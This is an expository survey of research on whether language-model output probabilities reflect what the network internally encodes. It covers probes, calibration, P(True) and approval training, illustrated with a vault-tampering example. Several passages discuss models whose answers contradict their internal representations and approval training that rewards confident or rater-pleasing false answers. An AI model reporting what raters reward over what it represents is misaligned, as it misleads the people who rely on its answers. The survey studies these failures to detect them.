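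This test catches some misreports that coherence checks would miss, such as a network that reports a low chance of tampering but still sends for a guard on the right nights. It wouldn't catch a network whose decisions follow its false reports. Even an agent that picks both its reports and its actions at random passes, according to Yamin and colleagues, so passing doesn't prove that the reports reflect what the network knows.

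The remaining option is to look inside the network. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. One copy, trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, agreed with that assistant 84% of the time. The other, trained on the user's actual choices, agreed with it 69% of the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to decode each model's beliefs about the user, then put those beliefs into the explicit formula for choosing a flight. The copy trained on the ideal assistant did about as well as its decoded beliefs allowed. The copy trained on actual choices had more information about the user in its internal states than its recommendations used.

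## Does the probability of a sentence measure belief in it?

Applying Bayes' rule to explanations requires the probability that each hypothesis is true. A language model's $p(z)$ is instead the probability that the text $z$ comes next, which can be very different. For example, people often write "Lightning never strikes the same place twice," which is false, but few have ever written the true sentence "Lightning strikes the Empire State Building about 20 times a year," which refutes it. A perfect predictor of text should therefore give the proverb the higher probability. Using these probabilities as priors would heavily favor the falsehood from the start.

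The probability that a sentence comes next and the probability that it is true follow different rules. Only one text can come next, so the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one, whereas the probabilities of claims can add up to more because many claims can be true together. A weaker claim is also always at least as likely to be true as a stronger one that implies it. For example, "someone tampered with the vault or the sensors" is at least as likely to be true as "someone tampered with the vault", but it is almost certainly less probable as text.

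A sentence's probability carries some information about its truth, since people write many true things, but it is unreliable even in extreme cases. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models' predictions don't reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones.

### Length and phrasing

Every extra token multiplies the probability of a sentence by a number below one. Suppose one hypothesis about the vault takes 8 tokens and another takes 20, and each token has a probability of 0.3. The longer hypothesis starts out 0.3¹² times as probable as the shorter one, or about 1.9 million times less probable. If each night's evidence favored the longer hypothesis by 9 to 1, it would take seven nights to become the more probable of the two. This penalty differs from a preference for simple explanations because it applies equally to a wordy description of a simple event.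 Averaging the log probability over the tokens is a common remedy that removes much of the penalty, but the average is no longer a probability that Bayes' rule can use.

Different phrasings of one idea also take probability from each other. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" is sensible, but the model puts much of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't an option. Similarly, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

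Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing out how probable the answer was before the model saw the question:

$$\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{a neutral lead-in})}$$

With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. A more basic drawback for a posterior over explanations is that the correction also removes the prior, because the number it divides out reflects the answer's plausibility as well as its phrasing.

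Another test reversed the sentence. Given "The bar closed because", GPT-3 assigned a log probability of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" and −20 to "it was 3:30AM", a 55-fold difference in probability between two equally good answers. When the reason came first and the model scored "the bar closed", both versions got about −12. The scored text was the same in both cases, so the two phrasings no longer competed for probability. But reversing the sentence raised accuracy over the whole dataset for only four of the eight models, so competition between phrasings can't be the only problem.

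In Bayes' rule, the likelihood $p(x \mid z)$ already has this reversed form, because it is the probability of the same data $x$ under every hypothesis. The prior $p(z)$ is the probability of a different sentence for each hypothesis, so differences in length and phrasing affect it fully.

### The probability of "yes"

One way to avoid the effect of phrasing is to ask the model whether the hypothesis is true and use the probability of a one-word answer. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" to examine whether we can infer a credence, the philosophical term for a degree of confidence in a claim, from such an answer.

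The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence. This comes out too low, because "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" mean the same thing and have probabilities of their own. Adding up all the affirmative answers helps, but some probability still goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke", so the totals for yes and no don't sum to one. The next step is to count only affirmations and denials:

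$$cr(z) = \frac{P(\text{affirm})}{P(\text{affirm}) + P(\text{deny})}$$

If "Yes" and "No" are the only words counted, this depends only on the margin between their logits.

Keeling and Street reject this rule too, because it ignores answers such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express a view. Suppose a model gives 40% to "Yes", 5% to "No" and 50% to "probably". The formula returns 0.89, although the model's most likely reply is a hedge. To include hedges, the rule would have to combine the probability of each word with the confidence that the word expresses, and they see no obvious way to do that. They also point out that rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can change the probabilities, and that any rule tied to one wording is arbitrary. They conclude that it is unclear at best how to infer credences from output probabilities, even if models have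 credences.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define credence by the same formula and defend it. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and call the summed probability of the affirmative answers the assent probability. They exclude hedged answers because a model should say "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and nobody could check whether it does so if the hedges were already part of the credence. On their view, "I am quite sure that p" assents to p and adds a comment, and only the assent counts.

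This is a reasonable answer about hedges, but it doesn't address the objection about wording, since a definition that relies on one chosen question is what Keeling and Street call arbitrary. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a better reply. They infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and find that, for highly capable models, it is useful for predicting responses to new prompts. If one number predicts the answers to many differently worded questions, we don't have to define belief by the answer to any one of them.

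Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures "revealed belief" and fails for a model that can answer contrary to what it believes. That case matters most for the vault. They also argue that models trained only to predict text generally have no beliefs, because nothing in that training makes truth the standard for their internal states. Hu and colleagues used such a model as their scorer.

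### True against false

In a closely related method, P(True), the model judges a statement or a proposed answer. The score is the probability of "True", often divided by the total for "True" and "False", as in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026). Because every hypothesis is scored on the same word, length and rare vocabulary matter much less. But the method assumes that the model's judgment in this format expresses what it knows.

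Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, avoid asking for a judgment. They measure how probable the same claim is after an introduction that describes it as factual, $q_1(z)$, and after one that describes it as non-factual, $q_0(z)$. Then they apply the odds form of Bayes' rule:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{true} \mid z)}{P(\text{false} \mid z)} = \log \frac{q_1(z)}{q_0(z)} + \log \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

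If a rare name makes the claim a thousand times less probable after both introductions, the factor cancels. They tested this on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages:

| Score | AUC, English | AUC, average of eight languages | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.725 | 0.644 | 0.299 |
| P(True) | 0.618 | 0.591 | 0.339 |
| P(True), normalized against "False" | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.206 |
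| Contrast of the two introductions | 0.778 | 0.689 | 0.115 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the stated confidence and the share of statements that are true. The contrast clearly does best on this measure, but its average Brier score of 0.2405 is only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Most of its probabilities are probably close to one half, which keeps them from being badly wrong but makes them weak evidence. The text probability does surprisingly well in English, perhaps because the dataset's true and false statements resemble each other in form.

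The contrast also assumes that writers don't regularly present myths as fact. If they do this with a particular myth, a good text model should assign it a higher probability after the factual introduction, and the method will count that as evidence for the myth.

### Adding up the paraphrases

Another approach keeps the probability of the text but adds it up over every phrasing with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a second language model to sort answers into classes, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all count together. The probability of a class $k$ is

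$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z \,:\, B(z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

where $B$ is the sorting function. In practice they sample many answers and count. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence: among questions where the leading answer had 70% of the probability, it was right about 70% of the time.

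Their explanation is that training should correct miscalibration when doing so is easy. If a model gave 70% to answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce its training loss, so training should already have lowered them. This explanation applies only if the model can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give a Paris-type answer. With chain-of-thought reasoning it often can't, and calibration broke down there, as it did after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. That's awkward for a method that scores chains of reasoning. It's also awkward for Hofweber and colleagues, because the best-calibrated models here are the ones they say generally have no beliefs.

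Training rewards a network for matching the answers in its training text, so its probabilities are calibrated to truth only on subjects where those answers are mostly true. Adding up the probabilities of every phrasing of the proverb that lightning never strikes the same place twice would give a good estimate of how often people assert it, but not of how likely it is to be true.

### Estimating a distribution or predicting a response

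Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that much of the confusion comes from treating two tasks as one. In distribution estimation, the model should reproduce the frequencies in its data. In response prediction, it should give the best single answer. They illustrate the conflict with a biased coin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but writers report heads 75% of the time because they habitually say "heads". The correct probability for "heads" is then 75% for a model of text, 100% for a model meant to guess correctly, and 60% for one meant to report the coin's bias.

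It's easy to see why the best guess gets 100%. Let $\theta$ be the chance of heads and $q$ the probability with which the model says "heads". The expected accuracy is

$$\theta q + (1-\theta)(1-q)$$

which keeps rising with $q$ whenever $\theta$ is above one half. With $\theta = 0.6$, always saying "heads" is right 60% of the time, while saying it 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. So training that rewards correct answers should push output probabilities towards certainty. Wagner and Abend therefore think that many reports of overconfidence in instruction-tuned models describe a category error by the researchers: the probability of giving an answer was never supposed to equal the probability that the answer is right.

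Even a pure text model gives the wrong probabilities for events if writers leave out the obvious. Language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the color of a yellow one. Wagner and Abend propose having the model write the probability as part of its answer, which they call second-order prediction. If the model is asked for the chance of heads, "60%" is the accurate answer, so the pressure towards certainty disappears. They admit that current models often state poorly calibrated numbers and that long lists of options with probabilities are unwieldy. But they regard these as failures of knowledge or reasoning that ordinary training can improve, whereas correcting a bias in token probabilities requires changing the data or the training objective.

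Their argument is convincing about models rewarded for correct answers, but it doesn't rule out token probabilities in general. Suppose training uses questions with verified answers and penalizes the model by the log loss,

$$-\theta \log q - (1-\theta)\log(1-q)$$

This is smallest at $q = \theta$, so the probability of the word "heads" becomes an estimate of the event's probability. This is close to the separate estimator with dedicated training that Wagner and Abend allow for. Researchers can also adjust the reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards correct answers and also trains the model so that agreement among its sampled answers tracks correctness, without using any stated confidence.

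### Stated and token probabilities in 2026

The confidence a model states in an answer does not agree closely with the probabilities of the answer's tokens, as it should if both measured one underlying credence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the log probabilities of an answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variation in the model's stated confidence.

Whether token probability or stated confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones depends heavily on how researchers measure them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four datasets. They kept the answers, the stated confidence and the grading fixed, and varied only the text that came before each answer when they read its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally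 produced the answer. Its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUC for stated confidence stayed at 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change clearly reversed which score ranked the answers better. Keeling and Street's worry about wording is therefore a large practical problem, at least in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four larger models showed similar shifts.

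Stated confidence also depended on wording. It was 0.114 higher when Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer in its standard form than when they supplied a less common form, but only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. So the phrasing of a true hypothesis can affect its stated probability more than the fact that it is true.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what a model's stated confidence measures. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". Across four models without reasoning, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. But stated confidence predicted the later choice much better than it predicted correctness,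 with a median difference in AUC of 0.20, compared with 0.018 for token probabilities.

The model could produce that pattern simply by withholding every answer whose stated confidence fell below some threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's choice but barely predicted correctness. This difference also appeared in four reasoning models. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to stand by an answer, which isn't what a prior or a likelihood should contain.

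These results don't refute Wagner and Abend, whose argument concerns what models should aim for, not how well today's models achieve it. They do mean that a developer can't get a trustworthy posterior just by asking a model for percentages. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) suggests a partial improvement. Because a printed "95" is only one draw from the model's probabilities over digits, the paper averages over those probabilities instead, and finds information there that the answer's own token probabilities lack.

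Words such as "unlikely" must also be translated into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests this translation by having a model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. A model that uses only a few distinct values can't recover every number, however consistent it is. Coarse values are a particular problem for Bayes' rule, because a model may round the prior of a one-in-a-million hypothesis to zero, and no evidence can then raise it.

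### A posterior about texts or about the world

If the prior and likelihood in Hu and colleagues' method are probabilities of text, they give a valid posterior over texts, which measures how likely a writer would be to supply a particular middle given the beginning and ending. That is the right quantity for the hungry cat example. It may also be why the scorer rated a repetition of the arithmetic problem above a correct solution, since repetition is easy to predict.

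For the vault, the same calculation would give the probability of an event if the scorer's training text recorded the world faithfully. If a scorer were trained only on inspectors' records, and those records covered a representative sample of vaults, left nothing out and always described the same finding in the same words, the frequency of each sentence would equal the frequency of the event it describes. Text from the internet covers events unevenly, leaves many out and describes the same event in different words.

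With an ordinary scorer, the prior has to measure how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and the likelihood has to measure how the sensors would behave if it were true, not how a document asserting it would continue. Stories about a stolen diamond tend to mention an alarm, because an unnoticed theft makes a poor story. A text model may therefore underestimate how often the readings stay normal after a theft. Because this error is in the likelihood, it can repeat with every observation, unlike the errors that length and phrasing cause in the prior.

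Replacing the text probabilities with credences introduces a counting problem. Suppose the model's credence is 0.9 that the diamond is safe and 0.02 that someone tampered with the readings, which gives odds of 45 to 1. If the search finds 10 phrasings of the safe hypothesis and 50 of the tampering hypothesis, and each phrasing gets the full credence, the totals are 9 and 1, so the odds drop to 9 to 1 only because the search found more phrasings of tampering. Text probabilities avoid this because paraphrases share a single total. A system that uses credences has to group the paraphrases first and count each meaning once. It also has to make the hypotheses mutually exclusive, as different texts automatically are, because different claims can both be true.

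All of these mismatches can occur without the network being dishonest. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why a network trained only on text might encode truth. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. Tracking whether statements are false therefore helps to predict what comes next. A network could encode that the lightning proverb is false and still give it a high probability, because both help it to predict text. A probe that marks the proverb as false would then disagree with $p(z)$.

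## Why would outputs and internal representations disagree?

A network's output can differ from what its internal states encode, as in the lightning proverb example. Other disagreements have different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

### Two states, one prediction

Suppose a panel on the vault lights up twice a day. In the morning it shows green if the diamond is in the vault and red if it is gone. In the evening it tests its bulbs by showing green or red at random. One afternoon, a network has to predict the next color.

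| Hidden state | This evening | Tomorrow morning |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the vault | Green 50%, red 50% | Green |
| Diamond gone | Green 50%, red 50% | Red |

Let $b$ be the probability that the network's internal state gives to the diamond being in the vault. The probability of green this evening is

$$0.5\,b + 0.5\,(1-b) = 0.5$$

whatever $b$ is. A network that represents a certain theft therefore gives the same output as one that represents a certainly safe diamond. But the two situations call for opposite predictions tomorrow morning, so a good predictor has to tell them apart.

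The difference can be recovered from the probabilities of longer continuations. Green tonight and green tomorrow has probability $0.5b$, and so does red tonight and green tomorrow, so adding the two gives exactly $b$. If $b$ is 0.9, for example, each continuation has probability 0.45, and the sum is 0.9.

More generally, write $\eta$ for the list of probabilities that the network gives to the hidden states, and $M$ for the table of each state's chances of producing each next symbol. The next-symbol probabilities are $\eta M$, so two different beliefs $\eta$ and $\eta'$ produce the same output whenever

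$$(\eta - \eta')\,M = 0$$

In the panel example, both rows of $M$ are (0.5, 0.5), so this holds for every pair of beliefs.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such hidden distinctions in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One of their training processes generates bits in triples. The first two bits are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it still matters for the third. An ideal observer who doesn't know where the triples begin can reach 36 distinct beliefs about the process, and many of these share a next-bit prediction.

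Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the trained network's internal states to the ideal beliefs, then compared distances between pairs of beliefs. Distances in the network's representation matched distances between ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. So the network represented some situations differently even though the correct next output was the same.

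The information appeared only in the joined states of all the layers, not in the last layer or any other single layer. A network can drop a distinction before the output if the next symbol doesn't depend on it, so a probe on the final state alone could miss it. In theory, a recurrent network has to store these distinctions to predict as well as possible, because it carries everything forward in one running state. A transformer can look back at the earlier text, so for transformers the same claim is a hypothesis that the experiments support. One hand-built transformer solves the three-bit task without representing the beliefs linearly.

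Those networks dealt with at most five hidden states and three symbols. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters, such as F, Q and V, generated by a hidden process. The researchers invented three of the four families of processes for the study, so those three are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with a best-layer R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across 40 processes.

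Those figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences with only short-range patterns. A stricter test compares how well the internal states and the true next-letter probabilities predict the beliefs. The internal states predicted them better in two of the four families, and in roughly half the cases in a third. In the fourth, the next-letter probabilities determine the beliefs, so no difference is possible.

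Balcells and colleagues also trained readouts on the models' intermediate layers, and in most models the best readout predicted the next letter better than the model's actual output did. So outputs can lose information even about the next letter. Pushing a model's internal state towards a different belief moved its predictions towards those the belief implied, but pushing it towards a random belief did not. It remains unclear whether the part of the belief that is irrelevant to the next letter influences later predictions.

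A network's internal beliefs can also be simplified. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes running in parallel. The networks tracked each process separately, using about 10 dimensions instead of the 242 that a joint representation would need. Early in training, they did this even when the processes were linked, although ignoring the link made their predictions worse. A network might likewise track "someone tampered" and "the recorder is faulty" as if they were unrelated. Even a perfect reading of its internal states would then give only an approximate posterior.

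The evening prediction of a 50% chance of green is not dishonest, because it is accurate and matches what the network represents about the evening. But it shouldn't be read as a statement about the diamond. A scorer that gives probabilities for whole texts avoids this problem when the text continues to the morning, but only for facts that eventually affect the text. If the panel had no morning display and nobody ever wrote about the diamond, no continuation would depend on the diamond, and training on prediction would not reward the network for tracking it.

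### Imitating errors

When the text itself contains mistakes, an accurate prediction can contradict what the network encodes. Suppose that 1% of documents come from authors who have swapped two labels and so get 95% of them wrong, while everyone else gets 5% wrong. These numbers are invented. After three wrong labels in a row, the probability that the author has swapped them is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95^3}{0.01 \times 0.95^3 + 0.99 \times 0.05^3} \approx 0.986$$

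so the next label will be wrong with a probability of about 0.94. A good predictor should give the false label 94%. To do that it has to work out which label is true, since that is how it can tell which one the author will write.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested this on 11 language models that are now old. Their prompts contained up to 40 labeled examples from classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In some prompts, they switched the labels by a fixed rule. They tracked how the answer developed by applying the model's own output weights to its state at each intermediate layer, a technique called the logit lens. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and switched labels until about layer 13 of 28, then diverged.

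| GPT-J, average accuracy on 14 tasks | Correct examples | False examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Everything after layer 16 switched off | 64.0% | 47.7% |

Switching off the later layers recovered about 10 of the 28 points lost to the false examples. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Certain late heads attended to earlier items of the same class and copied their false labels. Removing five of them reduced the performance gap between correct and false examples by 38.9% on average, with little loss when the examples were correct.

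This is better evidence than a successful probe would be, because the logit lens reads the state the same way the network's own output does. But the final answers may not have been errors. After 40 consistently switched labels, a sensible reader might conclude that the labels had new meanings. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found more groups of heads involved in handling false examples, and showed that heads of this kind also contribute to ciphers and base-8 addition, where a model has to follow an unusual rule. Removing them to make a model more truthful could therefore damage useful abilities.

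Common misconceptions are a cleaner case because the prompt doesn't supply the error. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong, each with correct and incorrect answers. On four models, they compared probes with three output-based scores: P(True), next-token uncertainty, and the variety of meanings among several sampled answers. The output-based scores had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.64, so some were worse than guessing, while the probes reached 0.80 to 0.94.

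On ordinary questions the gap nearly vanished. For Qwen2-7B, they compared P(True) with a simple internal score, which measures whether the model's state is closer to its average state for correct answers or for incorrect ones:

| Dataset | AUC, P(True) | AUC, internal states |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
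| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The exact size of the gap on misconceptions is uncertain, because P(True) scored 0.64 for Qwen2-7B in the comparison of four models and 0.48 here. The gap is large with either score, and it appears where we would expect imitation to produce one.

It is harder to say whether the models know the misconceptions are false. The probes learned from TruthfulQA's own labels, which P(True) doesn't use. A probe could do well by recognizing popular myths, even if the network didn't represent them as false. The transfer results give this worry some support, since probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other three datasets. Training on several datasets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models, which suggests that the models have a more general signal that probes trained on TruthfulQA alone don't find.

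The network also seems to use the information the probe reads, at least a little. When Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's internal states along the probe's direction as the model wrote answers, its error rate fell from 56% to 52%. Pushing them the opposite way raised it to 61%, and pushing them in random directions made almost no difference.

If the output is the probability of a text, a high score for a myth is an honest report of what people write. P(True) is different because it comes from asking the model whether a statement is true. If the internal state represents the myth as false and the model still answers "True", the output is not an honest report. Even then, "dishonest" suggests an aim to mislead, and imitation explains the answer without one. Cho and colleagues interpret the result differently. They take the output to express the model's belief and the probe to detect whether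 that belief is correct, which would make the output honest but mistaken.

### Different routes to an answer

A probe and a direct question can also disagree because they draw on different computations. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) studied such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using yes–no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). The output measure was the probability the model gave each answer after reading the question. The linear probe was trained on the model's final state after it had read the question together with a candidate answer. Only the probe's state had processed a candidate answer, so judging an answer may use different information from producing one.

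They then sorted the disagreements by how confident each method was. In what they call confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "deception", the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They put that word in quotation marks and say they don't mean to attribute intention to the models. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

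| GPT-J, accuracy (%) | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

The most informative row is the weighted average, where adding the output to the linear probe raised accuracy on SciQ by 1.9 points. The output shouldn't have helped if it were only a distorted copy of what the probe reads, so it carried information that the probe had missed.

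Most of the mismatches between output and probe didn't look like deliberate falsehoods. On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, since it was less confident on the questions it got wrong. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", but the outputs there were barely better than guessing, and the probe often made confident errors too. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the CREAK results substantially.

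The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on each dataset. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, its outputs beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but fell 1.7 points short on BoolQ. The extra labels may therefore explain part of a probe's advantage over the outputs of a model that wasn't fine-tuned. The experiments used small, old models and one prompt per dataset, and models that researchers deliberately train to answer falsely may behave very differently.

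An overconfident output can distort the posterior as much as a deceptive one. If the output probability is 0.95 but the internal evidence supports 0.60, the reported odds are 19 instead of 1.5, an overstatement by a factor of nearly 13. Overconfidence is easier to correct, because a researcher can use questions with known answers to measure how often the model is right when its output probability is 0.95, and then adjust every such output. This correction doesn't help when the output and the internal state strongly favor opposite answers, unless the researcher can tell which outputs to reverse.

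Calling an output "dishonest" implies that the network has one belief and that the output departs from it. When the probe and the output each capture information that the other misses, the network may have no single belief to report. "Overconfident" or "inconsistent" describes these outputs better.

### Training on approval

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to follow instructions, first on example answers and then on people's preferences. In the usual method, raters compare answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes highly rated answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior. The ideal result of this training has the same form as the target in Zhu and colleagues' method: each answer's original probability multiplied by $\exp(\beta r)$, where $r$ is its reward.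 For a yes–no question, this simply shifts the margin:

$$\text{new margin} = \text{old margin} + \beta\,\bigl(r(\text{YES}) - r(\text{NO})\bigr)$$

Suppose the original model gives YES 60% and NO 40%, so the odds are 1.5. If $\beta$ is 3 and raters' approval is 1 higher for YES than for NO, the odds become 1.5 × e³, or about 30, and the probability of YES rises to 97%. The formula does not include the model's internal state. In the vault example, raters who see three normal readings will tend to approve of "the diamond is safe", and training will favor that answer even if the model's internal state encodes the tampering.

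Training for approval can also reward a model for sounding confident. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave reward models the same response with either a high or a low confidence score attached. Every reward model tested tended to give a higher reward to the version with the high confidence score, though to differing degrees. A model trained on such rewards tends to get more reward when it sounds sure, whether or not it is right.

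Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured calibration before and after instruction tuning. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and read the probabilities of the answer letters. The table gives the calibration error:

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
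| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, tuning added 13.1 percentage points of calibration error even though accuracy rose by 3.7 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points of error.

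The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. P(True) averaged 15.8 points higher when an answer was in the model's turn of the conversation than when the same answer was in the user's turn, and the calibration error was 9.8 points higher. A system that uses P(True) to score hypotheses can reduce this bias by presenting each hypothesis as something the user wrote. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the answers of Llama 2's chat version also depended more on the wording of the question than the original model's did.

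We can't attribute all of this to preference training, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compare models from before and after the whole tuning process, which usually includes supervised training on example answers as well. Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration in the untuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested. Benchmarks contribute too, because most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so a developer who trains for high scores trains the model to guess.

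Further supervised training can also undo the damage that reinforcement learning does to calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning and were then trained on the same data in different ways. Supervised training reduced the calibration error to 0.034, while more reinforcement learning left it at 0.135. Training directly on preferred and rejected answers produced a pattern like that of reinforcement learning.

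Reinforcement learning doesn't always hurt calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) rewarded a model according to its confidence, as measured by its own token probabilities. This improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy. The effect on calibration seems to depend more on what the reward favors than on whether there is a reward.

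None of these calibration experiments examined the models' internal representations, so they don't show whether those changed along with the outputs. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B before tuning, after supervised training and after the full process, and ran similar tests on Mistral 7B. In each version, they found the direction that best separated true statements from false ones, such as claims about which country a city is in, and these directions were very similar across versions. On the fully tuned Llama, probes built from the original model were at most 4 percentage points less accurate than probes built from the tuned model itself, and were sometimes more accurate.

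Pushing the tuned model's internal state along the direction found before tuning switched its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as using the tuned model's own direction did. Tuning left this direction mostly unchanged, though it considerably changed the one that governs refusals of harmful requests.

This supports the idea that tuning changes answers more than it changes the representation of truth, at least for simple statements in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two aren't completely separate, because training on answers adjusts weights throughout the network. Du and colleagues found that tuning adds new representations of facts, while the old ones still work. They also found that a small group of neurons known to regulate confidence had hardly changed, so it's still unclear what inside the network makes tuned models more confident.

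Wagner and Abend argue that for a model that learned to pick the best answer, a 97% probability on YES may not be a report of belief. If so, calling it dishonest would misread the number. "Dishonest" fits much better when the model internally represents NO as probable but answers YES because raters reward YES. In this case, unlike the others, the training itself favors the false answer because people will accept it. This can happen without any intention to deceive, but it misleads someone who relies on the answer just as deliberate deception would.

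## How much more do internal states reveal than output probabilities?

No single figure describes how much a network's outputs leave out, because the gap between probes and output scores depends on the questions and on which output score is used. Probes do much better than output scores on common misconceptions but barely better on ordinary science questions. Two studies of the gap reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that a probe ranked answers to factual questions 40% better than the best output score did. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that the output scores already contained most of what a probe could read, but the threshold applied to them was badly placed.

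### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs that combine a correct answer $a$ to a question $q$ with a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be some way of scoring answers. The model's knowledge, relative to that score, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

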